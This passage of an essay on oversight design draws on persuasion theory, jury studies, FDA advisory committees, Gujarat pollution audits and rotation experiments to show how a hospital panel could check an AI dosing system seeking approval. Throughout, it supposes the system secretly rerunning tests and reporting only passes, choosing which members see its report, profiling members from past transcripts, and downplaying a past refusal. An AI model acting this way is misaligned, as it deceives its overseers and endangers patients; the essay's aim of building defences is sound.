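The problem is worse when members don't know who has read the report. Suppose two members each think they have a 40% chance of benefiting, which would rise to 80% if they learned that the other would benefit. They weigh gains and losses equally. If one of them always reads the report and the other relies on that, the sender wins approval 40% of the time. The sender can instead secretly choose, case by case, whether to show the report to one member, the other or neither. As long as each believes that the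 other has probably read it, both will approve when asked. With these numbers, the sender can show the report to neither member in 37.5% of cases, which raises its approval rate to 62.5%.

Caillaud and Tirole note that this scheme fails if members tell each other before the vote whether they have been asked to approve without reading. The chair of the hospital's panel could ask each member, in front of the others, what they checked and what they took on trust. This would take a few minutes and is probably the easiest of the protections that can be drawn from these models.

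In the model, the sender's best target is often the most favourable member whose endorsement the others would still believe. A known enthusiast is useless because the others assume that the enthusiast didn't read the report. If the pharmacist has a reputation for caution but is mildly in favour, the system would do best to focus on persuading the pharmacist.

Advice between members can mislead even when everyone wants the right decision. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016), in *Swing voters curse in social networks*, study groups in which some members have information and privately recommend a vote to others. If some advisers reach far more people than the rest, following their advice can make the majority less accurate, because a few opinions then decide many votes. Their laboratory experiment supported this prediction.

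### Giving the decision to the most demanding member

If the statistician's threshold determines how good the sender's test is, the hospital might let the statistician decide alone. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, shows that this is the best rule in one model. A lobbyist provides a public test, members can then put effort into investigating privately, and they all vote at the same time. The members agree that good policies should pass and bad ones should not, but differ in how sure they need to be. No other voting rule in this model approves more good policies, approves fewer bad ones or requires less effort from any member.

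Much of the protection comes from the decision-maker's power to investigate, even though nobody ends up using it. People who decide alone have the strongest reason to check, because whatever they find is certain to affect the decision. The lobbyist would rather supply convincing evidence than have the decision-maker investigate. Suppose the statistician would approve without opening the logs only with a belief of at least 0.9 that the system is safe. The sender's test then has to raise that belief to 0.9, and the chance of approving an unsafe system falls from 10.7% to 4.8%.

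Members of a group may leave the checking to one another. Akkar cites Persico's finding that rules requiring large majorities often discourage members from gathering information. But Persico's model has no outside sender, so it doesn't account for how a strict rule can push a sender to supply better evidence.

In Akkar's model, panel members never misjudge the evidence, but the hospital's statistician might. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, a single member wrongly approves 30% of the time, twice as often as a unanimous panel, even when the panel's members share half their errors. A lone decision-maker is also easier to persuade privately, and the hospital may not know in advance who its most demanding member is. Unanimity already gives that member a veto. The hospital can probably get much of the benefit of letting that member decide alone by also giving them access to the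 logs and enough time to use them.

### The argument against unanimity

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) make the best-known objection to unanimity. They argue that it can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones. Their model has no interested party supplying the evidence. Each juror starts with a private piece of evidence and can't share it.

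Suppose the dosing system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each of the five members has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If they all vote as their clues suggest, a panel that requires unanimity approves an unsafe system 0.24% of the time. But the nurse, holding an unfavourable clue, may reason that this vote matters only if the other four members approve. In that case the other four probably hold favourable clues, which together outweigh the nurse's one, so the nurse votes yes.

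When others reason the same way, a yes vote becomes weaker evidence of a favourable clue. In equilibrium, members with unfavourable clues vote yes about 58% of the time, and the panel approves 17.8% of unsafe systems and only 51.2% of safe ones. Majority rule with honest voting would do better on both counts, approving 16.3% of unsafe systems and 83.7% of safe ones. Enlarging the unanimous panel to ten members raises the share of unsafe systems approved to 20.3%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the result that the chance of a wrongful conviction does not approach zero even in a very large jury.

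Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this in the laboratory with groups of three and six, some of which could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence, but the groups' decisions did not follow the prediction. The working paper, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), reports that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. It explains the difference by allowing for random mistakes in how people vote.

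Theorists have also questioned the assumption that jurors can't talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the model and identifies conditions under which jurors have good reason to vote honestly. In those cases, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. The nurse on the hospital's panel can mention the doubled doses before the vote, and then doesn't need to guess what the others know.

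The objection is also weaker when the sender supplies most of the evidence. In Alonso and Câmara's model, everyone sees the same test result, so another member's vote reveals nothing new. On real panels, members share some of the evidence, but each may also know things the others don't. The more useful knowledge of this kind they have, the more the hospital needs them to share it before voting, particularly if all five must agree.

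### Following a shared expert

A panel can also fail to use what its members know because they defer to a common source. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, tested this with committees of seven or 15 people that voted by majority on whether a prize was in a blue or a yellow box. Each person received a private clue that was right 65% of the time. In the main version, everyone also saw the same expert clue, which was right 70% of the time. Members could not talk to each other, and each committee played 60 rounds.

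The expert was right more often than any single member, but less often than the committee would have been if everyone had voted according to their own clue. Voting that way, committees of seven would have been right 80.0% of the time and committees of 15 would have been right 88.7% of the time. Members could have done very slightly better by using both clues in the best way, which would have meant following their own clue more than 90% of the time when it disagreed with the expert's.

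In fact they followed their own clue in only 35% of such cases in the smaller committees and 31% in the larger ones. Committees of seven decided as the expert advised 97.8% of the time, and committees of 15 always did. The large committees were therefore no more accurate than the expert alone, and they did significantly worse than similar committees without an expert. The difference was not significant in the small committees, partly because some members of the small committees without an expert voted against their own clues. Behaviour hardly changed over the 60 rounds, although participants saw the right answer after each one.

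When Kawamura and Vlaseros lowered the expert's accuracy to 60%, people mostly followed their own clues, so they were not just copying any public information. Questionnaire answers suggested that most participants had severely underestimated how much accuracy a group gains by combining independent clues. Those who understood this could do little to improve the group's accuracy, because the majority followed the expert.

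This expert had no interest in the outcome, so a panel could lose its members' knowledge in the same way even with an honest dosing system. A system that is usually right may be more accurate than the nurse, the pharmacist or the statistician, so each of them may sensibly defer to it. But if all five members defer, the panel is only as reliable as the system it is supposed to check. The hospital could guard against this by collecting each member's observations of the system at work before anyone reads the safety analysis, and giving them their own agenda item.

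The experiment doesn't show how much discussion would have helped. It also gave every member a useful clue, whereas some members of a real panel may know nothing about the system except what it tells them. If so, the panel loses no information when those members defer to the system, and it was only nominally independent from the start.

### Assumptions that fail for real panels

The models of public tests and private messages assume that members update their beliefs perfectly. A single person who did so could never expect to do worse by hearing evidence, since they could always ignore it. The quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues did not update perfectly, since they would have done worse by listening to Claude unless it was truthful more than about 55% of the time. The 10.7% chance of approving an unsafe system under unanimity is therefore closer to the risk for a very careful panel than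 to a worst case.

Members also have to know how often an unsafe system would pass the test. A statistician might work this out from the test's design, but a patients' representative may assume that any system that passed is safe. The sender has to know how much evidence each member requires. A dosing system with transcripts of earlier hearings could estimate this, and publishing members' thresholds in advance would make that easier.

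The most doubtful assumption is that the sender is bound by the test it announced. Bardhi and Guo consider this reasonable when a research department designs a test before it knows how good its invention is, or when an industry body has to follow published disclosure rules. Neither case fits a dosing system that has already read all the logs and can choose what to report.

Breaking this assumption does a lot of damage. An unsafe system passes the test in the unanimity example 10.7% of the time. If it can secretly run the test ten times, with independent results, and report only a pass, its chance of getting at least one pass rises to 67.8%. The statistician would think a pass makes the system 80% likely to be safe, when the true figure is 39%. To prevent this, the hospital could register the test before anyone runs it, have someone other than the sender run it, and record every result.

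The panel could in principle demand a more informative test than the one the sender prefers. Alonso and Câmara note that voters would do best to promise to reject any proposal without a fully informative test. But voters would not keep that promise, because if the sender ran a very good but imperfect test and the system passed, a majority would want to approve it.

Voting separately on whether to ask for more evidence may not solve this. In *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) find, in theory and in an experiment, that members are more likely to vote for information, compared with what they would pay for it individually, when they disagree beforehand and expect to agree afterwards. A panel whose members all lean towards approval may therefore ask for too little. The hospital's board could instead set the minimum test itself and bar the panel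 from voting until the system has taken it.

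## Drug advisory committees in the United States

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs the clinical trials and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Like the hospital's dosing system, the company is seeking approval and has produced most of the evidence. But unlike the hospital, the FDA employs scientists who assess the data and present their own analysis. In difficult or controversial cases, the agency also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who vote in public. The FDA then decides, and doesn't have to follow the vote.

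*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how the FDA's drug advisory committees work. A committee normally has 11 members, who serve for four years. One represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry but can't vote. The FDA often adds specialists for a single meeting, and it writes the questions for the committee in advance. Over a day, the company and the agency's staff present their analyses, members question them, the public can speak, and the members debate and vote. The FDA later publishes a full transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

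Outsiders have little time to prepare for committee meetings. In its *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that briefing papers typically become public only two business days before a meeting, and asked for five to seven. With more time to read, a critic might notice, for example, that a safety analysis leaves out patients with kidney failure.

### Voting in turn or all at once

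Until the summer of 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chair asked a Dr. Katona to start, and Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of being too accommodating to drug companies. Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time and explained their votes afterwards. At first they often voted by raising their hands, and later by pressing buttons.

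In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA recommended simultaneous voting mainly because of the risk of herding, in which members follow earlier votes. It was also concerned that remarks made during a vote could sway the remaining voters or change the meaning of the question.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how often committee members followed one another, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs between 1996 and 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of the votes were unanimous, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. The drugs voted on sequentially came earlier and might have been easier to judge, so this difference doesn't prove that members followed one another. They therefore fitted a model in which every member has a private opinion and some also take earlier votes into account. They estimated how many did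 so partly from the order of the sequential votes, and used the simultaneous votes to see how members vote when they have nobody to follow.

Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, which members would have cast differently without seeing the earlier ones. An average question had 13 voters, so this amounts to slightly more than one herd vote per question. One such vote can turn a 12-to-1 result into a unanimous one, so even a few can hide a lot of disagreement. In simulations where the committee started out undecided, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

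Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% versus 38%). This is another drawback of rotation, but the hospital can avoid most of it by having everyone vote at the same time.

Urfalino and Costa are less worried about herding. They read the transcripts of 38 votes from January 2005 to July 2007, of which 17 were unanimous, and concluded that most of these reflected real agreement among experts. They based this partly on the fact that large majorities were common and close votes rare, but herding would produce the same pattern.

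They also found that members who voted aloud sometimes answered a different question from the one the FDA had asked. In 2005, 17 members voted that the benefits and risks of Vioxx supported selling it again. Six added qualifications, such as "only for children" or only at a lower dose, but all 17 votes counted as support for the same proposal. At another meeting that year, a member changed a "no" to a "yes" because colleagues had voiced the same reservation. If the hospital's statistician votes "yes, if doctors keep control of insulin", the chair shouldn't count this as support for the whole proposal. The panel could vote on the insulin condition separately.

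### Better discussions, and perhaps better decisions

Simultaneous voting may also change what members say before they vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016, argues that members have more reason to ask what their colleagues think when they can't see anyone else's vote before casting their own. After committees switched to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that mentioned a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more even.

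The researchers also used software to measure the range of word meanings in each transcript, as a sign of how many topics the meeting covered. Discussions became broader by this measure, and the increase accounted statistically for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes. This suggests that Newham and Midjord's explanation is incomplete, though a wider range of meanings is only a rough sign that members shared more useful facts.

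*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the agency puts on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
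| Drug with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended a similar share of drugs in both periods (67% and 72%), so they had not simply become more cautious. But all committees changed their procedure at once, leaving no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. There was also more time for problems with the earlier drugs to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

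Even that result could have another explanation. The share of drugs with a boxed warning from the start rose from 39% to 53%, so the FDA may have been giving some warnings earlier, whether or not its committees' advice had improved.

Medical device panels provide a counterexample. In *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels*, Gibbs and Gibbs (2018) compared 37 votes from before a switch to simultaneous blind voting, which they date to 2010, with 52 votes from after it. They did not find that the later votes were more divided, though they note that the quality of the applications might have changed. Some panels may also have been voting by a show of hands since 2007, which would have made the later switch matter less.

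Voting at the same time adds almost no burden, so the hospital doesn't need conclusive evidence to adopt it. The hospital should keep the discussion, because *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimates that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate.

But shared training can still lead members to make the same mistake. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* describes 37 meetings of a panel on heart and circulatory devices, in which members from similar specialties used similar language and tended to vote alike. A second kidney specialist would probably add less to the hospital's panel than someone from another field.

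### Named votes and secret ballots

FDA officials read each committee member's name and vote into the public record. The agency rejects secret ballots because it wants to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call the current system "secret-public" because votes are secret only until everyone has voted.

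In their earlier paper, they use a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to explain when secrecy helps. Suppose a doctor runs trials for a company and fears that voting against its drug would end that work. A secret ballot protects the doctor because the company can't tell who voted no. But if the doctor owns shares in the company, the doctor profits from approval whether or not anyone sees the vote, so secrecy doesn't help. A public vote at least lets outsiders notice that shareholders keep voting yes. Secrecy also fails when a vote is unanimous, since everyone knows how each member voted.

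An AI sender could use a record of named votes and reasons to work out whom to persuade next time and how. The hospital could give this record to its board and keep it out of the dosing system's data. Publishing the record would let patients scrutinise the panel, but a system with internet access could read it too.

### Members with ties to the company

Experts who know a drug well have often worked with the companies that make such drugs, so the FDA sometimes gives them waivers to serve despite financial ties. After the 2005 meeting on Vioxx and two similar painkillers, a study for *The New York Times* found that ten of the 32 members had ties to drug companies.

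The kind of tie seems to matter. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour. The effect was strongest for members who served on advisory boards only for that company. Their odds of voting in its favour were 4.97 times those of members without ties, which would mean an 83% chance if members without ties had a 50% chance. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, or a 54% chance on the same assumption, and this difference could be due to chance.

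Someone who advises several competitors has less to lose by disappointing one of them. But a company may choose advisers who already like its drug, so the payments may not have caused the difference in votes.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a less consistent pattern. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but significantly less likely under a broader measure. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports that average expertise fell sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. The hospital therefore has good reason to exclude a pharmacist who advises only the dosing system's developer, but weaker reason to exclude one who has worked for several competing developers.

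Members can also have indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. In 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. In 11%, the group received money from the company whose drug was under review, and the representatives often didn't disclose their membership at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed votes. The hospital should still ask its patients' representative who funds any group they belong to, since a charity that depends on the developer for funding might be reluctant to criticise the developer's system.

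### Aducanumab

The FDA's review of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an example of a regulator working too closely with a sponsor. The evidence that the drug slowed cognitive decline was weak, but patients had few alternatives. Between July 2019 and July 2020, the FDA and Biogen held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges about the drug. Congressional investigators found that at least 66 of the calls and emails were not properly documented, according to the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2023).

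The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency had done this only nine times before, mostly for cancer drugs. *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA guided Biogen in drafting the company's sections and that Biogen could see the agency's internal comments. The document also did not adequately explain that FDA staff disagreed about the drug, according to *Congressional Report Exposes Flaws in Alzheimer's Drug Approval, Demands Reform*.

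The committee met in November 2020, and none of its members voted to recommend traditional approval (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). Public Citizen then complained about the collaboration, and the FDA reviewed its own conduct. It finished the review in May 2021, but the findings became public only 19 months later, in the congressional report. In June 2021, the FDA instead granted aducanumab accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on an indirect sign that a drug is likely to help patients.

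After an 18-month investigation, the staff of two House committees published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), which calls the FDA's review process atypical. The FDA's internal review had found that its collaboration with Biogen "exceeded the norm in some respects". Biogen defended the integrity of its actions. According to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022), the FDA said that its officials had acted appropriately, but the agency had already begun to follow the report's recommendations.

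The outside experts resisted a document that the sponsor had helped to write, so a joint document does not always mislead a panel. But they were specialists who could question both the company and the agency for a day, and a less expert panel might not have noticed what was missing. The FDA's staff should have given the panel a separate assessment to compare with Biogen's, because members couldn't easily tell from the joint document whether the FDA had checked a claim or only agreed to include it.

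The hospital could make the same mistake without any secret meetings. If the chair asks the dosing system to turn its safety analysis into a neutral two-page summary for the panel, the system will have written both its own document and the assessors' document. Someone else should write the summary from the logs before seeing the system's version, and include any disagreement among the hospital's staff.

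### Advice that doesn't bind

The FDA was able to approve aducanumab because committee votes are only advice, but it rarely goes against a clear vote. In the study of 563 meetings, the agency followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones. As with judges and juries, some of this agreement probably comes from seeing the same evidence, so the figures don't show how often the committees changed the FDA's decision.

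Making every vote binding would create a different risk, because the FDA could not correct a bad recommendation. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler calls the vote a victory for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. The week before, *This Week at FDA*, a RAPS newsletter for regulatory professionals, reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

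The hospital could make only the panel's refusals binding. If the panel refused, the dosing system could not act alone, but if the panel approved, the hospital's board could still say no. The same rule at the FDA would have stopped the approval of aducanumab in 2021 and left the agency free to reject the peptides. At the hospital, the rule would also block some safe systems. The board would need to watch for this, because patients who miss out on a safe system are harder to identify than patients harmed by an unsafe one.

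An advisory panel also has little influence if nobody asks for its advice. The FDA decides whether most drugs go to a committee, and by 2021 only 6% of the drugs it approved had gone to one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Some people have proposed ending committee votes, but agency officials defended them as a way to make a committee's views clear (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). Committees were still voting on individual treatments in July 2026, when one considered therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, RAPS reports. The hospital should decide in advance which changes to the system's powers must go to the panel, so that managers who expect a refusal can't avoid asking.

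### Where the comparison with a drug company ends

The FDA employs scientists who would check the data even if it had no advisory committees. The hospital's panel has no such staff, so if its members only read the system's analysis and vote, they copy the most visible part of the FDA's process but leave out the part that checks the data.

Approval also means something different for software, because a developer can update a dosing system overnight, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after the committee has voted. The hospital should therefore approve a particular version with a specific set of powers, and the panel should review any update that could change the doses patients receive.

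A drug company that misleads a regulator can lose money, and its executives can lose their jobs. An AI system has no money or job to lose, so the hospital can deter deception only by penalizing the developer, which may not know what its system told the panel.

Contacts are easier for the hospital to record than for the FDA. Congressional investigators had to go through more than 500,000 documents to reconstruct the FDA's dealings with Biogen, according to Public Citizen, and some calls had no proper record. The hospital can require members to contact the dosing system only through software that saves every exchange.

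## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and experiments on rotating officials

If the hospital has someone check the dosing system's analysis against the logs, it has to decide who chooses that person and who pays. The clearest experimental evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. When the scheme began in 1996, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

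As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, allowed those certificates to be revoked for false reports, and barred auditors from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

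The three-year limit was a form of rotation, but it didn't prevent this. A factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one.

### Changing who appoints and pays

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. The others had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

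Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 28.8 percentage points higher for auditors under the old system than for the colleges. The reforms cut this gap by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

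About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%.

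The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for factories far above the limit, so other factories had less reason to respond to an honest report. An honest check of the dosing system's logs would also have little effect if the hospital ignored moderately bad findings.

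### Which reforms mattered

The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would have achieved alone. But several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system. So the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the new scheme, or from higher incomes making auditors more honest in general.

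The evidence for two parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but everyone in that group became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

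Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe from the factory. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even if someone occasionally checked the work. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would have a reason not to measure.

This is another reason for the hospital, not the developer, to choose who checks the logs. The hospital should also pay that person the same whatever they find, and have someone else repeat part of the work. Suppose the statistician checks 50 patients' records for harm and a second person rechecks ten of them at random. If the statistician got ten wrong, the second person has a 92% chance of rechecking at least one of those, but the chance falls to 36% if the statistician got only two wrong. A small recheck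 is good at exposing a careless checker but could easily miss a rare and serious mistake.

The hospital could also put a false harm rate into a practice file to see whether anyone on the panel noticed, as long as it corrected the figure before a real decision. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it.

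An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. The colleges could remeasure pollution, but nobody can check whether a panel was right to refuse a system that then never ran. Only wrongful approvals would come to light, so a bonus for correct verdicts would encourage members to refuse. The hospital could instead reward accurate measurements, such as a harm rate that matches an independent recount.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

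Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors for its own scheme, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a particular factory.

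In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also made random assignment the rule in a national audit scheme. Under the scheme, auditors can't audit a project if they wrote its environmental impact assessment. A similar rule at the hospital would stop a statistician who had helped test the dosing system for its developer from later checking it for the panel. The national rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits assigned by a project's own backers, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment.

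### Rotating officials who might take bribes

Gujarat's experiment changed who appointed the auditors, but it didn't test how long an auditor should stay with one factory. Abbink studied this in a Bonn laboratory in *Staff Rotation* (1999), after the German government had decided to rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption. The final version appeared in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

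Participants, mostly students, played a 30-round game as either a firm or an official. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the offer. The official then chose between an honest option and a harmful one, which gave the firm 20 talers more, cost the official six, and took three from each of the 16 other participants. Accepting an offer carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

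When the same firm and official played together in every round, the average offer was 2.93 talers and officials chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds. When the software paired them at random each round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers (a drop of 43.7%) and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds. Harmful choices fell by a larger proportion than offers because officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. They could no longer expect the same firm to reward them in the next round.

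The data on fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so Abbink did not assign participants to the two arrangements at random. But later studies found similar effects on officials. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions.

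### Company auditors, loan officers and bank examiners

Results from real workplaces are less consistent. In the United States, a partner can lead the audit of a public company for at most five years before a colleague must take over. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, examined this rule using confidential data from the audit regulator. The sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, the study found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

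Five years may be too short for familiarity to do much damage. Audit firms also had the next partner shadow the current one before the change, and auditors worked more hours after a handover. But the company still paid the same audit firm, so a new partner had the same commercial reason to keep the client happy, much as a new auditor did under Gujarat's old system.

In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, the same researchers found that partners who left an audit early were more likely to have had serious quality problems, such as accounts that the company later had to correct. They found no such link when partners left early because of retirement or promotion. If the hospital's pharmacist leaves the panel halfway through a term without an obvious reason, the board should ask why and perhaps recheck some of that pharmacist's work.

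Rotation had a clearer benefit inside a commercial bank that routinely moved loan officers between borrowers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that officers who expected to be moved wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news about whether borrowers would repay. Admitting a problem harmed an officer's career less than having a successor discover it.

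This can work without anyone offering a bribe. A nurse who voted to approve the dosing system last year may be reluctant to report evidence that the vote was a mistake. If the nurse knows that someone else will review the same logs next year, reporting the evidence now becomes the safer choice. The effect would probably be weaker on a panel whose members' careers don't depend on their verdicts.

Bank regulators disagree about how much rotation they need. In 2024, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for not rotating the case managers who oversee large banks. GAO was concerned that long postings encourage close relationships with bank managers. Two other federal regulators rotate comparable staff every five years, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026). ABA Banking Journal (2026)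 reports that by June 2026 the FDIC had carried out one of GAO's four recommendations but still had no rotation schedule.

There is better evidence that the choice of reviewer matters. Some American banks alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare how the two treat the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often, and that state regulators' closeness to the local industry could explain part of the difference. The hospital could alternate its own panel with one from another hospital. If only the outside panel kept finding problems, the board would have reason to examine its own panel more closely.

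### From bribes to familiarity

A dosing system can't pay the pharmacist, so Abbink's results do not transfer directly. But after reading 50 accurate reports from the system, the pharmacist may stop opening the logs. The experiments on repeated contact with AI described earlier were too short to show how strong this habit could become over years.

The system could also do something closer to a favour. If it drafts the pharmacist's paperwork every evening, switching it off would give the pharmacist an extra hour of work a day. This could affect the pharmacist's vote even if no one intended it as a bribe. The hospital could avoid the problem by giving panel members a different system for their own work.

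Rotation might therefore help by replacing members who have come to rely on the system. However, its effect would differ from that in Abbink's game, where both sides kept meeting strangers. At the hospital, only the reviewers would change, and the system would learn more from each new pharmacist about which arguments work on pharmacists. Deleting the system's transcripts of earlier hearings, or blocking its access to them, might therefore be just as important as rotation. None of these rotation studies involved an AI sender, so the claim that rotation protects a panel from one is an inference.

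### What a new reviewer doesn't know

Suppose the panel refuses to let the system change insulin doses because the system made errors after a change of shift. Two years later, all five members are new and the system applies again. If they ask it why the last panel refused, it can describe the errors as a minor fault that an update has fixed. Rotation would then make the panel more dependent on the system. To prevent this, departing members should leave notes for their successors. A clerk without a vote could keep them where the system can't edit them. New members could also sit in on a few hearings before taking over, as audit partners do.

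Members also lose knowledge that is hard to write down. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 examinations of American bank holding companies. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, financial data and market prices, and measured how far the examiner departed from the prediction. Examiners departed further when they visited the bank or worked nearby, and their departures helped predict the bank's later behaviour. The researchers conclude that close contact gives examiners information that isn't in the accounts. The effects of visits and distance were small, about 12% and 15% of the average departure.

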